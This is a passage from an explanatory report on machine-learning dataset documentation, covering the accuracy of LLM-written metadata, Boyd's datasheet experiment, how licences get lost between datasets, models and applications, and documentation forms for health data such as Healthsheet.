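Some of the missing knowledge is held by people who never see the form. *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on fieldwork at two data-processing companies and interviews with 30 data workers and computer-vision practitioners. It reports that many decisions about how to produce image data go unrecorded, and it proposes "reflexivity", in which those involved consider together the social and intellectual factors behind their work. Heger and colleagues describe this approach as including examining clients' power over annotators and questioning labels such as race and gender. This requires far more of a company than filling in a card. An annotator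 who depends on a client for work may also be reluctant to criticize the client's labels in writing.

### How accurate is automatic documentation?

The practitioners wanted software to do as much of the writing as possible. Language models can already extract answers from a paper or describe a dataset from its files, and researchers have measured how well they do each.

*Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) reports an early test of two models on 12 papers about scientific datasets. GPT-3.5 was 81% accurate and Flan-UL2 69%, but GPT-3.5 was more likely to invent information. Both models are now long out of date.

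*CroissantMiner*, from October 2026, is a much larger test with newer models. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper in one pass, scored 0.709 out of 1. The score gives half credit for near misses on long answers and penalises a model for filling in a field that the paper does not cover, so it is not the share of answers that were correct. Another language model marked the long answers, and its marks were usually higher than people's when the two differed.

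Arda and colleagues had an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fill in the 30 fields for 102 papers, and 22 volunteers checked its answers against the papers. The volunteers found the answer partly or wholly wrong in 16.6% of 9,595 ratings. Of these faulty answers, 43% were incomplete, 19.5% had information that belonged in a different field, and only 9.7% (1.6% of all ratings) were made up. The true error rate could be higher, because volunteers may accept a plausible answer too easily.

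Dividing the work made the results worse. On the fields for responsible AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 2.4% of the documented information when it read the paper in one pass, but between 10.9% and 14.8% when the researchers split the task into stages or among specialised prompts. Sometimes one part of the system had found the information but put it under another heading. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but some of the difficulty comes from the form. The volunteers agreed slightly less than chance would predict on whether the model had correctly identified a dataset's "publisher", because some took this to mean the host, some the conference and some the authors' institution.

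*Less Is More?* (2026) reports that dataset descriptions written by language models match or exceed those in real open-data catalogues in most cases, and that they improve when the model sees sample records as well as column names. But technical inputs like these do not reliably produce an account of where the data came from, so the paper recommends asking for it explicitly or getting it from another source.

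Reading the paper solves this problem only if the paper is right. If the hospital's paper wrongly states that radiologists assigned the pneumonia labels, and a model copies that claim into the dataset's metadata, *CroissantMiner* would count the answer as correct. A search engine could then show the false claim to people who will never read the paper.

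## What readers do with documentation

Even a complete and accurate datasheet can affect only the people who open it, and they may still go ahead as planned. Researchers have studied the people who read datasheets much less than the people who write them. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, ran one of the few experiments that randomly assigned engineers to receive a datasheet or not.

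### Boyd's experiment

In July 2020 Boyd asked 23 people who work with machine learning to spend about 25 minutes planning a surveillance system for a chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software that would detect faces in its shops, and later recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Participants received this brief and 171 photographs of faces, described as a random sample of a larger dataset, and had to decide whether and how to use the data. Eleven also received a datasheet. Participants thought aloud while working on their own computers, and Boyd recorded their voices and screens.

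The task contained several ethical problems. About 71% of the photographs appeared to show men and 89% white people, so a model trained on them would probably work less well for everyone else. People had posted the photographs online for others to reuse, but the people pictured had not necessarily agreed to this. The datasheet disclosed both facts. It did not mention the shoppers' privacy or the danger of treating people as suspects before they had done anything, because these problems came from the plan rather than the data.

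Ten of the 11 people with a datasheet read at least some of it. Three remarked on its length and looked at something else, but came back to it when they had questions about the data.

| When participants first raised an ethical problem | With datasheet (11 people) | Without datasheet (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before any question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
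| When asked directly about ethical or legal issues | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

In the group given datasheets, the only participant who never raised a problem had not read the datasheet. Seven others raised one while working. Four of them were reading the datasheet at the time, and the other three were looking at the plan or the photographs, as were the four who spoke up in the group without datasheets. The difference between the groups therefore comes from people who reacted to something in the datasheet.

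One participant read the answer about confidentiality and asked, "So the subjects didn't give permission?" Another read how the images had been selected and began to worry that the system would work badly on darker skin. This supports Bender and Friedman's hope that a plain description of the data can prompt readers to ask ethical questions, even when the description itself contains none.

A third participant read the whole datasheet in order but dismissed many of the early answers, joking that they didn't matter for the task. Then the participant read that no one had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it, and said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

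The datasheet also reassured people. The participant who spent the longest on the ethical problems took its existence as a sign that somebody had already discussed some of the concerns. That participant kept asking questions anyway, but a reader in a hurry might not.

### How strong is the evidence?

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce a gap like 7 of 11 against 4 of 12. If the datasheet made no difference, the same 11 of the 23 participants would have spoken up in either group. Of the 1,352,078 ways to choose which 11 people get the datasheet, 203,413 (15%) put at least seven of those who spoke up in the datasheet group. Adding the splits in the other direction that are no more likely than the actual result brings the total to 22%, or p = 0.22. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they rule out chance.

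The share who spoke up was 30 percentage points higher with the datasheet (64% against 33%). The 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points lower to 59 points higher, so the result is compatible with a very large benefit or with none. It suggests that the datasheet helped, but 23 people are too few to be sure.

The measurement has weaknesses too. Boyd labelled the transcripts herself, and it was sometimes unclear whether a remark counted. She counted calling face recognition "scary", but not mentioning a troubling use of it without objecting. For one of the seven, the recording failed and she had only handwritten notes. According to the abstract, engineers with datasheets noticed problems "earlier", but Boyd did not trust the timings enough to compare them, so "earlier" can only mean that more of these engineers spoke up before the interview. The experiment also took place during the protests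 over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds.

Some participants who did not mention a problem may have noticed one and thought it irrelevant to a technical exercise. By the end of the interview, all 12 people without a datasheet had raised at least one problem. The datasheet may therefore have changed what engineers considered worth mentioning more than what they could notice. That would still be useful, but a manager could perhaps achieve as much by asking the team what might go wrong.

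*Right the docs* (2023), a paper on voice datasets, cites the experiment as "directly connecting datasheets as an artifact with improved practice". That overstates the finding, since the experiment measured what people said about an imaginary project.

### From noticing a problem to acting on it

Participants made few decisions during the 25 minutes. In the interviews, most discussed how to correct the imbalance in the photographs, but they disagreed about what a balanced dataset would be. Some wanted it to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and one wanted it to match the population of criminals. Two considered darkening the skin in photographs of light-skinned people, though one dropped the idea because facial features also differ. Many worried about privacy and consent, but only two considered doing anything about them.

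Four participants suggested looking for a different dataset, and all four had the datasheet. Fisher's test gives p = 0.04 for that split, which looks stronger than the main result. But anyone reading the transcripts afterwards could pick out many such comparisons, and some would look striking by chance. The difference is worth testing in a new experiment. The only participant who considered abandoning the project did not have a datasheet.

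None of this shows what engineers do on a real project. Boyd's participants got the datasheet along with the task, whereas most dataset users have to find one. The participants also had no deadline, no manager to persuade and nothing to lose by rejecting the data. One of them said it was "important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job", and Winecoff and Bogen list such constraints among the main obstacles to documentation having an effect.

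### How people read when they are choosing data

Liu, Xia and colleagues' *Toward Resource Rational Dataset Search Interfaces* (2026) gives a better picture of how people ordinarily read documentation. They surveyed 41 people who work with data, each of whom described one successful and one unsuccessful search for a dataset, and interviewed ten of them.

These people first looked at what they could check quickly for each candidate, such as the title, the source, the column names and a sample of the records. At this stage, the mere presence of documentation made a dataset seem more credible. One participant admitted that some documents were "not super useful" but still came away with a good impression. They read closely only later, if at all, when something in the data did not make sense. Readers may therefore miss even the most important warning if it is on page 12, unless the problem it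 describes has already confused them.

People also looked for different things depending on their purpose. Those training models or building automated systems cared about the data's structure, distribution and collection methods, while analysts wanted to know whether the data was complete enough to support a conclusion. Journalists and others who had to present the data to an audience could accept a flaw if they could explain it. The practitioners Heger and colleagues studied had trouble imagining a reader who did not know their data, and these differences suggest that they would need to imagine more than one kind.

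Several participants would rather ask a person than read a document. One journalist said that talking to the publisher was always more informative, but relied on documentation when a deadline was close. Time pressure may therefore increase the use of documentation in some jobs, even if it leaves less time for careful reading.

Finally, people who understood a limitation often accepted it. One chose a free dataset because its precision was good enough and the better one cost money. Another would use a flawed dataset with caveats if no other existed. That is reasonable for a news story, which can include the caveats, but riskier in a medical product, where the patient may never see them. An unchanged decision does not prove that the documentation failed, because the user may have read it and judged the risk acceptable.

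Liu and colleagues relied on what people remembered and told them, and did not check whether the chosen datasets were suitable.

They also reanalysed recordings of 36 people using a language-model tool that finds data and drafts an answer to a question. In one version, participants could inspect the tool's code and tables, and some did so carefully. One discovered that the tool had matched records by beach name, although different beaches can share a name. But participants concentrated on whether the tool had calculated correctly, and checked less consistently how the data had been collected or how much was missing. A correct calculation from unsuitable data still gives a bad answer. As more people use AI systems to find data, the data's limitations will have to appear beside the answer if anyone is to consider them.

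### Does more detail help?

In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested how much detail to give people about the data used to train an AI system. Their 32 participants preferred detailed explanations to brief ones, even though these took more mental effort. When given more detail, they also rated their own understanding and the system's fairness and trustworthiness more highly. Showing the information in stages did not reduce the effort, but it made participants feel they had learned more.

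This is evidence against shortening documents just to spare the reader. However, study participants usually read what they are given, while someone comparing 20 datasets may not. Higher trust is also a doubtful measure of success. If an explanation reveals that a model learned pneumonia from billing codes, readers should trust the model less.

Readers can also understand a description without being able to use it. *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025) gave people tasks with documented Wikipedia data, including versions that had been rounded or had random noise added to protect privacy. Participants struggled to calculate confidence intervals when combining several altered figures, and they had mixed views on how well the two methods protected privacy. For such data, a worked example or a few lines of code may help more than another paragraph of explanation.

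### Adding model cards and counting downloads

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, added detailed model cards to 42 popular Hugging Face models whose existing cards were sparse or missing. The additions were moderately associated with higher weekly download rates.

This result is closer to real use than Yang and colleagues' estimate for dataset cards, which relied on a program's predictions. But it concerns models, and more downloads of a model or dataset need not mean that people are making more suitable choices. A clear example of how to run a model could alone raise downloads. The result gives creators a selfish reason to write documentation, which is valuable given how little they write, but it is not evidence of safer use.

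### The German Credit correction

Researchers can also study readers through published papers, because a mistake in a dataset's documentation can show up in later work. German Credit is a dataset of 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Researchers often use it to test whether a model that predicts credit risk treats men and women equally.

The file combines sex and marital status in a single code. Single men share one value of this code with women who are or have been married, so nobody can tell the two groups apart. The dataset's original page, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), wrongly assigns every value to one sex. For example, it defines A92 as a woman who is divorced, separated or married, and A93 as a single man. A researcher who extracts "women" from the file therefore gets some single men as well.

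The correction, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (28 November 2019), explains that the borrowers' sex cannot be recovered. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, describe other mistakes in the original, including a reversed code for foreign workers that made it look as if fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German. They advise treating any experiment that uses sex from the original dataset as "noisy at best".

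Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, reviewed 142 publications. Of the 22 that used German Credit, ten reported extracting sex or gender. The review covers work published up to the end of 2021, so some or all of the ten may have appeared before the November 2019 correction or been nearly finished by then. The count therefore does not establish that nearly half of the teams ignored the correction. Simson and colleagues chose not to single out individual papers in the article, but they published their data, so somebody could date the ten and compare the periods before and after the correction.

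Some papers repeated the mistake after the correction. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (October 2021) still treated sex as a usable attribute of German Credit. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) lists gender among the dataset's features, as does *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025), more than five years after the correction. These examples don't show how common the mistake is or whether the researchers had seen the correction.

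They could easily have missed the correction, because it has its own page under a different name, and in August 2026 the original page still had the wrong codes and did not mention the new page. Many researchers also load the data through software packages. In the programming language R, the package described in R Documentation's *German Credit Data* supplies a gender column based on the faulty codes, while the one in R Documentation's *german {rchallenge}* uses the corrected version. A researcher's choice of package can therefore determine whether the mistake enters the analysis, even if the researcher never reads the documentation.

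The case is weak evidence that people disregard documentation, and if anything it suggests that they trusted it. The value A92 can't be interpreted without a table of codes, so anyone who extracted sex must have relied on the original table or on something derived from it. That documentation was wrong, and it harmed research for decades. Researchers also kept using face datasets after their creators had withdrawn them, but this too is weak evidence of disregard, because continued use does not show what the users knew.

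A hosting platform could prevent much of this with little effort by putting a notice on the old page, and package maintainers could add a warning that appears when the data loads.

### A trial that would answer the question

To find out whether documentation changes use, researchers would have to randomise people who choose data for a living and record what they choose. Suppose several hundred developers accept a paid two-week job building a model to help a walk-in clinic decide which patients may have pneumonia. They pick their training data from a catalogue in which some datasets suit the clinic and others have a serious flaw that is not obvious from the files, such as containing only emergency patients or having labels from billing codes. Half the developers, chosen at random, see an accurate datasheet for every dataset, and the other half see the short descriptions common online. All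 have a deadline and may use their normal tools, including AI assistants. No patient is treated with the models, and the organisers explain the flaws at the end.

*Rethinking Dataset Discovery with DataScout* (2025) studied 12 participants, who each brought a search of their own. These searches were more realistic than a shared task, but they had no correct answers against which to measure mistakes.

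The main outcome should be whether the finished model depends on an unsuitable dataset without an adequate remedy. Assessors who don't know which group a developer was in would judge this, and could also test each model on records from real walk-in clinics. They should also count the suitable datasets that developers rejected, because otherwise a datasheet that led developers to reject every dataset would look like a success. The software would log who opened the datasheets, but the main comparison should include all developers, whether or not they opened one, because going unread is one way documentation can fail.

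The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. For a standard comparison of two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold:

participants per group = 7.85 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the shares of each group with the outcome. The first row below uses the shares from Boyd's experiment, and the other rows assume that half the developers choose badly without a datasheet.

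| Outcome | Without datasheet | With datasheet | Participants in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises an ethical problem unprompted | 33% | 64% | 78 |
| Uses unsuitable data | 50% | 35% | 334 |
| Uses unsuitable data | 50% | 40% | 770 |
| Uses unsuitable data | 50% | 45% | 3,124 |

About 770 developers would be a more sensible target than 78, because small experiments often exaggerate effects and it is probably easier to prompt a remark than to change a decision. A trial of that size would detect a 10-point drop in bad choices across the whole group, which is what would happen if datasheets cut bad choices by 20 points among readers but only half the developers read them. If the cut among readers were only 10 points, the overall drop would be 5 points and the trial would need four times as many people. Where teams choose data together, the researchers should randomise whole teams and count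 each as one participant.

A third group of 385 could get the short descriptions and one question: "What could go wrong if you use this dataset for this job?" All but one of Boyd's participants could name a problem by the end of the interview, so this one-minute question might help people spot problems as well as a datasheet that takes days to write.

A trial of this size would be expensive because it would mean paying hundreds of professionals for two weeks of their time. A platform such as Hugging Face could run a cheaper trial by showing fuller documentation to a random half of visitors. This would reach thousands of people, but the platform would have to ask visitors why they wanted the data and later find out what they had built, as well as count downloads.

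## What happens to licences when data is copied and built into models

Developers can follow a dataset's licence only if it is still attached to the data they find. Many download a copy or a merged collection, and people who use a finished model may never see the data.

Suppose the city hospital from the earlier sections publishes its nurses' notes under a behavioural-use licence that bars anyone from using the notes, or a model trained on them, to diagnose patients without a doctor's supervision. Anyone who passes on the notes or the model must also pass on this restriction. A volunteer copies the notes to Hugging Face, a research group merges them into a large medical collection, a company trains a model on the collection, and a start-up builds the model into a symptom-checking app. The restriction reaches the app's users only if all four do the extra work of passing it on, and only the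 volunteer has seen the hospital's own page.

### Copying a dataset to a hosting platform

The volunteer has to find the hospital's licence, choose the matching label on Hugging Face and include the licence text. This is easy to get wrong. For example, when a project publishes its code and data together, people often mistake the code's licence for the data's.

The 2023 audit by Mahari and colleagues was the first large measurement of this step. They compared the licences they had traced for 1,858 text datasets with the labels on three websites. They reported that 72% of licences were unspecified on GitHub, 70% on Papers with Code and 69% on Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, 66% of licences were in a different use category (commercial, non-commercial, academic only or unspecified) from the one the dataset's author chose.

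Most of the licence mismatches the audit found on Hugging Face were missing labels. Its table shows 1,203 mismatches, or 65% of the datasets, slightly below the headline figure. In 894 of them, the platform listed no licence although the researchers found one. In another 175, it listed a licence but the researchers found none from the creator. Only 134 datasets, or 7% of the total, had a label that contradicted the creator's stated choice.

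Use of 432 of the datasets was limited to non-commercial or academic purposes. Hugging Face showed such a limit for only 93 of them (22%). It showed no licence for 217 (50%) and a licence allowing commercial use for 122 (28%). Some of the lost restrictions came from OpenAI's terms rather than from the datasets' creators.

### Merging it with other datasets

The research group has to list every source, keep each source's terms with its part of the data, and check that the terms are compatible. Even two share-alike licences may have incompatible terms. Mahari and colleagues found that people frequently replace share-alike terms with stricter or looser ones when they repackage data. After several rounds of repackaging, the record of the original sources is often lost.

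Data can pass from one dataset to another many times. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read the documentation of 83 popular text datasets used to refine language models, then the documentation of their source datasets, and so on. The agents found 430 datasets with 971 links between them. Mathematics datasets were on average almost three generations deep.

The creators of merged datasets don't always know what they have inherited. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of one collection, open-instruct-v1, was redundant because the same material had entered by more than one route. Another, Caco-1.3M, had inherited 38% of the problems in a mathematics test called Omni-MATH, although its creators had never added the test. The study did not examine licences, but someone who overlooks this much duplicated text will probably also overlook a clause about doctors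 in one source's licence.

### How two studies followed data into applications

A team at Queen's University in Canada published two studies in 2026 that trace data from datasets through models to applications. Both start with models on Hugging Face whose metadata lists the training datasets. The researchers searched GitHub for applications that use each model, and analysed the code to exclude those that only mention it. Each chain consists of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. If ten models are trained on a dataset and ten applications use each model, that dataset accounts for 100 chains, so popular datasets dominate the results.

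Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, built 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a model and an application, from 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. They selected the 28,724 chains in which all three items were labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). They scanned licence files and README pages for the licence text and copyright notice that these licences require, and counted a licence text as present if at least 90% of it matched the standard wording.

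| Items with a permissive label | Number | Full licence text | Licence text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. The design of the two platforms probably explains much of the gap. Developers on GitHub conventionally add a separate licence file, while those on Hugging Face usually put a licence name in the page's metadata. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 well-known publishers, seven had both the licence text and a notice.

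The term "permissive washing" exaggerates the problem, because a creator who labels a dataset "MIT" would have trouble objecting when someone treats it as MIT-licensed. But if the dataset has no licence notice, a developer who wants to comply has nothing to copy. Even when a dataset included all the required licensing information, only 16 of 58 links to a model (27.59%) preserved its notice. For links from models to applications, the figure was 121 of 2,104 (5.75%).

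The second study covers licences with real restrictions. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, found 765 different licence names and sorted 270 of them into seven categories:

- permissive
- copyleft, such as the GPL, which requires a whole derived work to use the same terms
- share-alike, which includes somewhat looser versions of that rule
- machine-learning licences, such as OpenRAIL, which limit use
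- Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations
- public domain
- unknown, for items with no licence or a vague one

The researchers discarded chains that contained any of the other 495 names, which left 232,270. In 62.3% of these, at least one item had an unknown licence. In the other 87,639, they checked whether the dataset's licence category was still among the application's labels. Permissive licences were still listed in 95.1% of cases, but each category with obligations was still listed in under 7%. Share-alike terms, for example, were still listed in 739 of 15,678 chains.

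The team's previous audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 91.1% of the application licences in its chains were permissive. An application built on permissive data would therefore also be labelled permissive about nine times in ten, even if its developer had never looked at the data's licence, so the 95.1% is not evidence that developers take care over permissive licences.

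### Where the restriction disappears

The company that trains a model on the hospital's notes has to name the dataset and write the restriction into the model's licence. But in August 2025, only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face listed a training dataset, and RedMonk (2026) found that almost 70% of models there had no licence.

Among chains with known licences, machine-learning licences were kept in 55.8% of steps from dataset to model, but copyleft licences were kept in only 0.9%. In the study, 1,656 applications use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model for comparing sentences. Its page lists the licence as Apache 2.0, but of the model's 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms.

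Another developer may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a narrower task. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, an analysis of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, describes large family trees of models made this way. At each generation, a developer may drop the hospital's term. *Don't Trust the Label* measures only two steps per chain, so it doesn't count losses between one model and the next.

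Finally, the start-up has to include the restriction in its app's terms and design the app so that a doctor reviews each diagnosis. At this step, applications kept machine-learning licences only 4.2% of the time. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has a machine-learning licence, and 314 of the 321 applications that used the model and had a known licence dropped it.

Copyleft showed the opposite pattern, surviving 39.0% of steps from model to application. Jewitt and colleagues point out that software developers have had decades of experience with copyleft and tools for handling it, while no comparable tools exist for restrictions on use. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that developers don't ignore all licences equally. The team's 2025 audit found that only 0.4% of machine-learning licences survived the same step. The higher figure for these licences in 2026 probably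 reflects a different selection of chains, not a tenfold improvement in behaviour.

### Multiplying the two steps

The rates for machine-learning licences give a rough estimate for the hospital's restriction, once the notes are on Hugging Face with the right label:

survival from dataset to application = 0.558 × 0.042 = 0.023

Of 1,000 chains that start with such a licence, 558 would still have it at the model and about 23 at the application.

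Multiplying the two rates is valid only if developers treat a model's licence the same way wherever it came from. But the 4.2% is an average over all models with a machine-learning licence, including those whose publishers chose the licence for their own reasons. If developers kept a licence twice as often when the model had inherited it from the data, the second rate would be 8.4% and the result 4.7%.

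The assumption can be far wrong for copyright notices. Multiplying 27.59% by 5.75% predicts that about 1.6% of applications would preserve both the dataset's notice and the model's. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues found 27 applications for which both notices existed upstream. At the predicted rate, fewer than one of these would preserve both, but 12 did. The sample is tiny, and a few careful projects could account for the result, but careful people may well choose to build on each other's work.

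The assumption also fails when a lost label comes back by coincidence. In 1,000 chains that start with a copyleft dataset, nine models would keep the label at the measured rates, and three or four applications would inherit it. But about 6% of all application licences in the 2025 audit were copyleft. If developers in the other 991 chains chose copyleft for their own code at that rate, about 60 more applications would have a matching label. The study would count these as survivals, although the developers may never have heard of the dataset.

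### A missing label is not a forbidden use

Most of the 314 applications that dropped StarCoder's licence may not do anything the licence forbids. A program that helps people write code has no obvious connection with surveillance or medical decisions. The studies recorded labels and files, not what the applications were for.

Some application developers may not have to pass on the licence text. The researchers identified applications by the code that loads a model, and such code often downloads the model from Hugging Face when the program runs. A developer who publishes only that code may not be distributing a copy of the model. However, the licence's limits on use would still apply to anyone who accepts the licence and runs the model.

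Whether a mismatch counts as a violation also depends on the rules researchers apply. Under the 2025 audit's rules, 35.5% of links from model to application broke the model's licence. For the same links, the figure was 3.2% under the European Union's table of compatible licences and 1.1% under another research group's table. The older tables do miss the special terms of machine-learning licences, as Jewitt and colleagues argue. But those licences usually let developers put their own code under a different licence as long as they include the original terms, so an application with an MIT label can still comply.

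However, if the start-up needs the hospital's permission, it still needs it after the company has removed every trace of the licence. The start-up may not need permission if a trained model does not count as an adaptation of the notes. The company could then be in breach while the start-up owes the hospital nothing.

A licence label does not create rights that the distributor never had. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated with an MIT licence label. Anthropic trained models on it, and a US court held that the training was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. The company settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

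All the dataset-to-model rates come from the small minority of models that declare their training data. Developers who disclose their data may be more careful about licences than others, or less careful if cautious companies keep quiet to avoid lawsuits. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues therefore do not extend their results to other models.

### Which step each remedy repairs

Researchers have proposed several repairs, most of which work at only one or two steps.

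| Remedy | Step it could repair | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance cards | Copying and merging | Someone having checked each source's licence |
| Required field for upstream datasets | Merging and training | Honest and complete answers |
| Automated tracing | Merging and training | Sources that creators mentioned somewhere |
| Bill of materials | Training and building an application | Information already on the model's page |
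| Licence checker | Choosing a licence for a model or application | Correct labels upstream |
| Contract or controlled access | The first release | The holder's ability to enforce it |

Mahari and colleagues built a tool that generates "Data Provenance Cards", which list the sources, creators and licences of the datasets a developer has used. Someone who merges two collections can also join their cards. The cards would have helped the research group keep the hospital's terms with its notes. But they rely on people checking licences by hand, which is slow. This checking reduced the share of datasets without a known licence from about 70% to 31%.

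A required field would take the least work, since Hugging Face already has an optional one for training datasets. Rondina and colleagues found that creators supply information when a site's structure calls for it, which suggests that more people would fill in the field if it were required. Jewitt and colleagues also want publishers to record the licence category of each dataset. A field that named only the merged collection would not be enough for the hospital, because the start-up would still have to find the notes among the collection's sources.

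Automated tracing could do that searching. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* that complying with dataset licences requires AI-powered tracing on a massive scale. Li and colleagues have shown that AI agents can rebuild much of a dataset's ancestry, with people checking the doubtful links. But the agents can't recover sources that a creator forgot to mention or concealed. If the research group had described its sources only as "public medical records", the agents couldn't have traced the data any further.

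A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. Software companies use these lists to find components with security flaws or awkward licences. An AI version also has fields for datasets, limitations and intended use, so in principle it could carry the hospital's restriction from the model to the app.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) automatically generated AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Every file had all the fields required by the format, but the average completeness score was 54 out of 100. The licence field was filled in for 73% of models and the datasets field for 39%. Nearly all the files had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

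None of the files included an intended use. The generator is probably part of the reason, because model cards often describe uses. Whatever the reason, the start-up could receive a valid file and not learn that a doctor is needed. The licence figure looks much better than RedMonk's, probably because Erfan and colleagues excluded the many models that hardly anyone downloads.

LicenseRec, the prototype licence checker from the 2025 audit, works at the last step. It compares an application's licence with those of its components and suggests a compatible one. It found a suggestion for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. But changing an application's licence does not change what the application does, and some conflicts cannot be resolved this way. If a model's terms forbid commercial use, no choice of licence will let a company sell an app built on it, so the company has to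 find another model.

Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who need compliance to add a contract or control access to the data. These measures do not depend on a label surviving when the data is copied, but they put the burden back on the hospital, which would have to approve users and monitor what they do.

Clarifying the licences of a few famous datasets may be the best place to start. In the 2026 study, 10% of the datasets with unknown licences accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model trained on such data had a definite licence. That is at most about 300 datasets, so a platform could contact their creators one by one. ImageNet-1K, a set of labelled photographs, alone reached 1,709 applications. Some of the others would be harder to fix. BookCorpus, for example, contains books that other people wrote, so its creators cannot grant permission for the text even if they answer.

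## Health data

A carelessly made copy of a medical dataset may lack the licence, as well as the details that show whether a model trained on it will work on patients. Often the original documentation didn't include those details either.

### What general forms miss

The datasheet questions cover labels, missing information and sampling, but they are general enough to apply to tweets or weather records. A dataset's creator can therefore answer all of them truthfully and still omit details that a clinical developer needs.

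Health datasets can leave out how doctors established a diagnosis. For *Healthsheet*, Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 experts about health datasets. One asked whether a heart attack was defined by a blood test or by symptoms, since the label "heart attack" is the same in both cases. The choice affects who is in the data, and the expert warned that some criteria leave out women and people from ethnic minorities.

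Machines and sites matter because a model can learn to recognise them. Suppose the city hospital from the earlier sections uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds. More of these patients have pneumonia, so a model could score well by recognising the portable machine's images and ignoring the lungs, which researchers call a shortcut. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a model can learn to find drains and therefore patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed.

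Developers also need to know who was excluded from the data. Rostamzadeh and colleagues give the example of the most widely used disability score for multiple sclerosis, which was originally based on men hospitalised by the United States Army during the Second World War. A trial that uses this score to select patients therefore relies partly on data from those men.

A blank in a medical record usually has a cause. Besides the readings that the hospital's nurses skipped, a test may be missing because the patient couldn't afford the journey to the appointment. Recorded values can also mislead. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) points out that pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. If the hospital used these devices, its note about filling in missing oxygen readings with the average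 would leave out the errors in the recorded readings.

### Healthsheet

Healthsheet is a datasheet that a team at Google Research adapted for health data. The team drafted a first version from the literature, sent it to 21 experts and revised it after interviewing them. The experts included clinicians, lawyers, ethicists and machine-learning engineers. Machine-learning researchers mostly raised concerns about the data's composition and versions, while clinicians raised device calibration, sites and inclusion criteria.

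The new questions are much more specific than those in a datasheet. Creators say whether each label is a gold standard, such as a cancer confirmed by biopsy, or a proxy calculated from other data. If a disease has several definitions, they say which one they used. They also report the model of the scanner or phone, the languages staff used with patients, and whether someone with a tremor could have used the study's app. One question asks whether healthy patients were recorded on one device and sick patients on another. A truthful answer would reveal the hospital's portable X-ray problem before anyone trained a model.

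The experts disagreed about a question on the demographics of the dataset's creators. Most wanted to keep it, and one reported that research teams were more diverse when they worked with public datasets. Four thought other questions should come first. One of them argued that the researchers' race may help explain why a cystic fibrosis dataset exists and a sickle-cell dataset doesn't, but does little to help interpret the data. The team kept the question and added another about the creators' expertise, which a developer can use more directly, for example by checking a skin dataset more carefully if no dermatologist helped make it.

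To test the form, the team filled it in for three public datasets. One was MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston hospital records, and the other two, MSOAC and Floodlight, were on multiple sclerosis. Nobody on the team had created these datasets, so they searched official websites, code repositories, papers and news articles. They could only assume that the drug company Roche had paid for Floodlight. It was especially hard to find out how the data had been acquired, and for some fields in MIMIC-III they never did. The trial showed how much an outsider cannot reconstruct, which is a good argument for asking creators to write the document. It did not show how long creators would take or what readers would do with the result. All the interviewees said they would use Healthsheets, but saying so in an interview is weak evidence that they would.

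### STANDING Together

The STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman and colleagues published in December 2024, set out what documentation for health datasets should contain without prescribing a format. They also include guidance for dataset users, whose role under datasheets is mostly to read the documentation.

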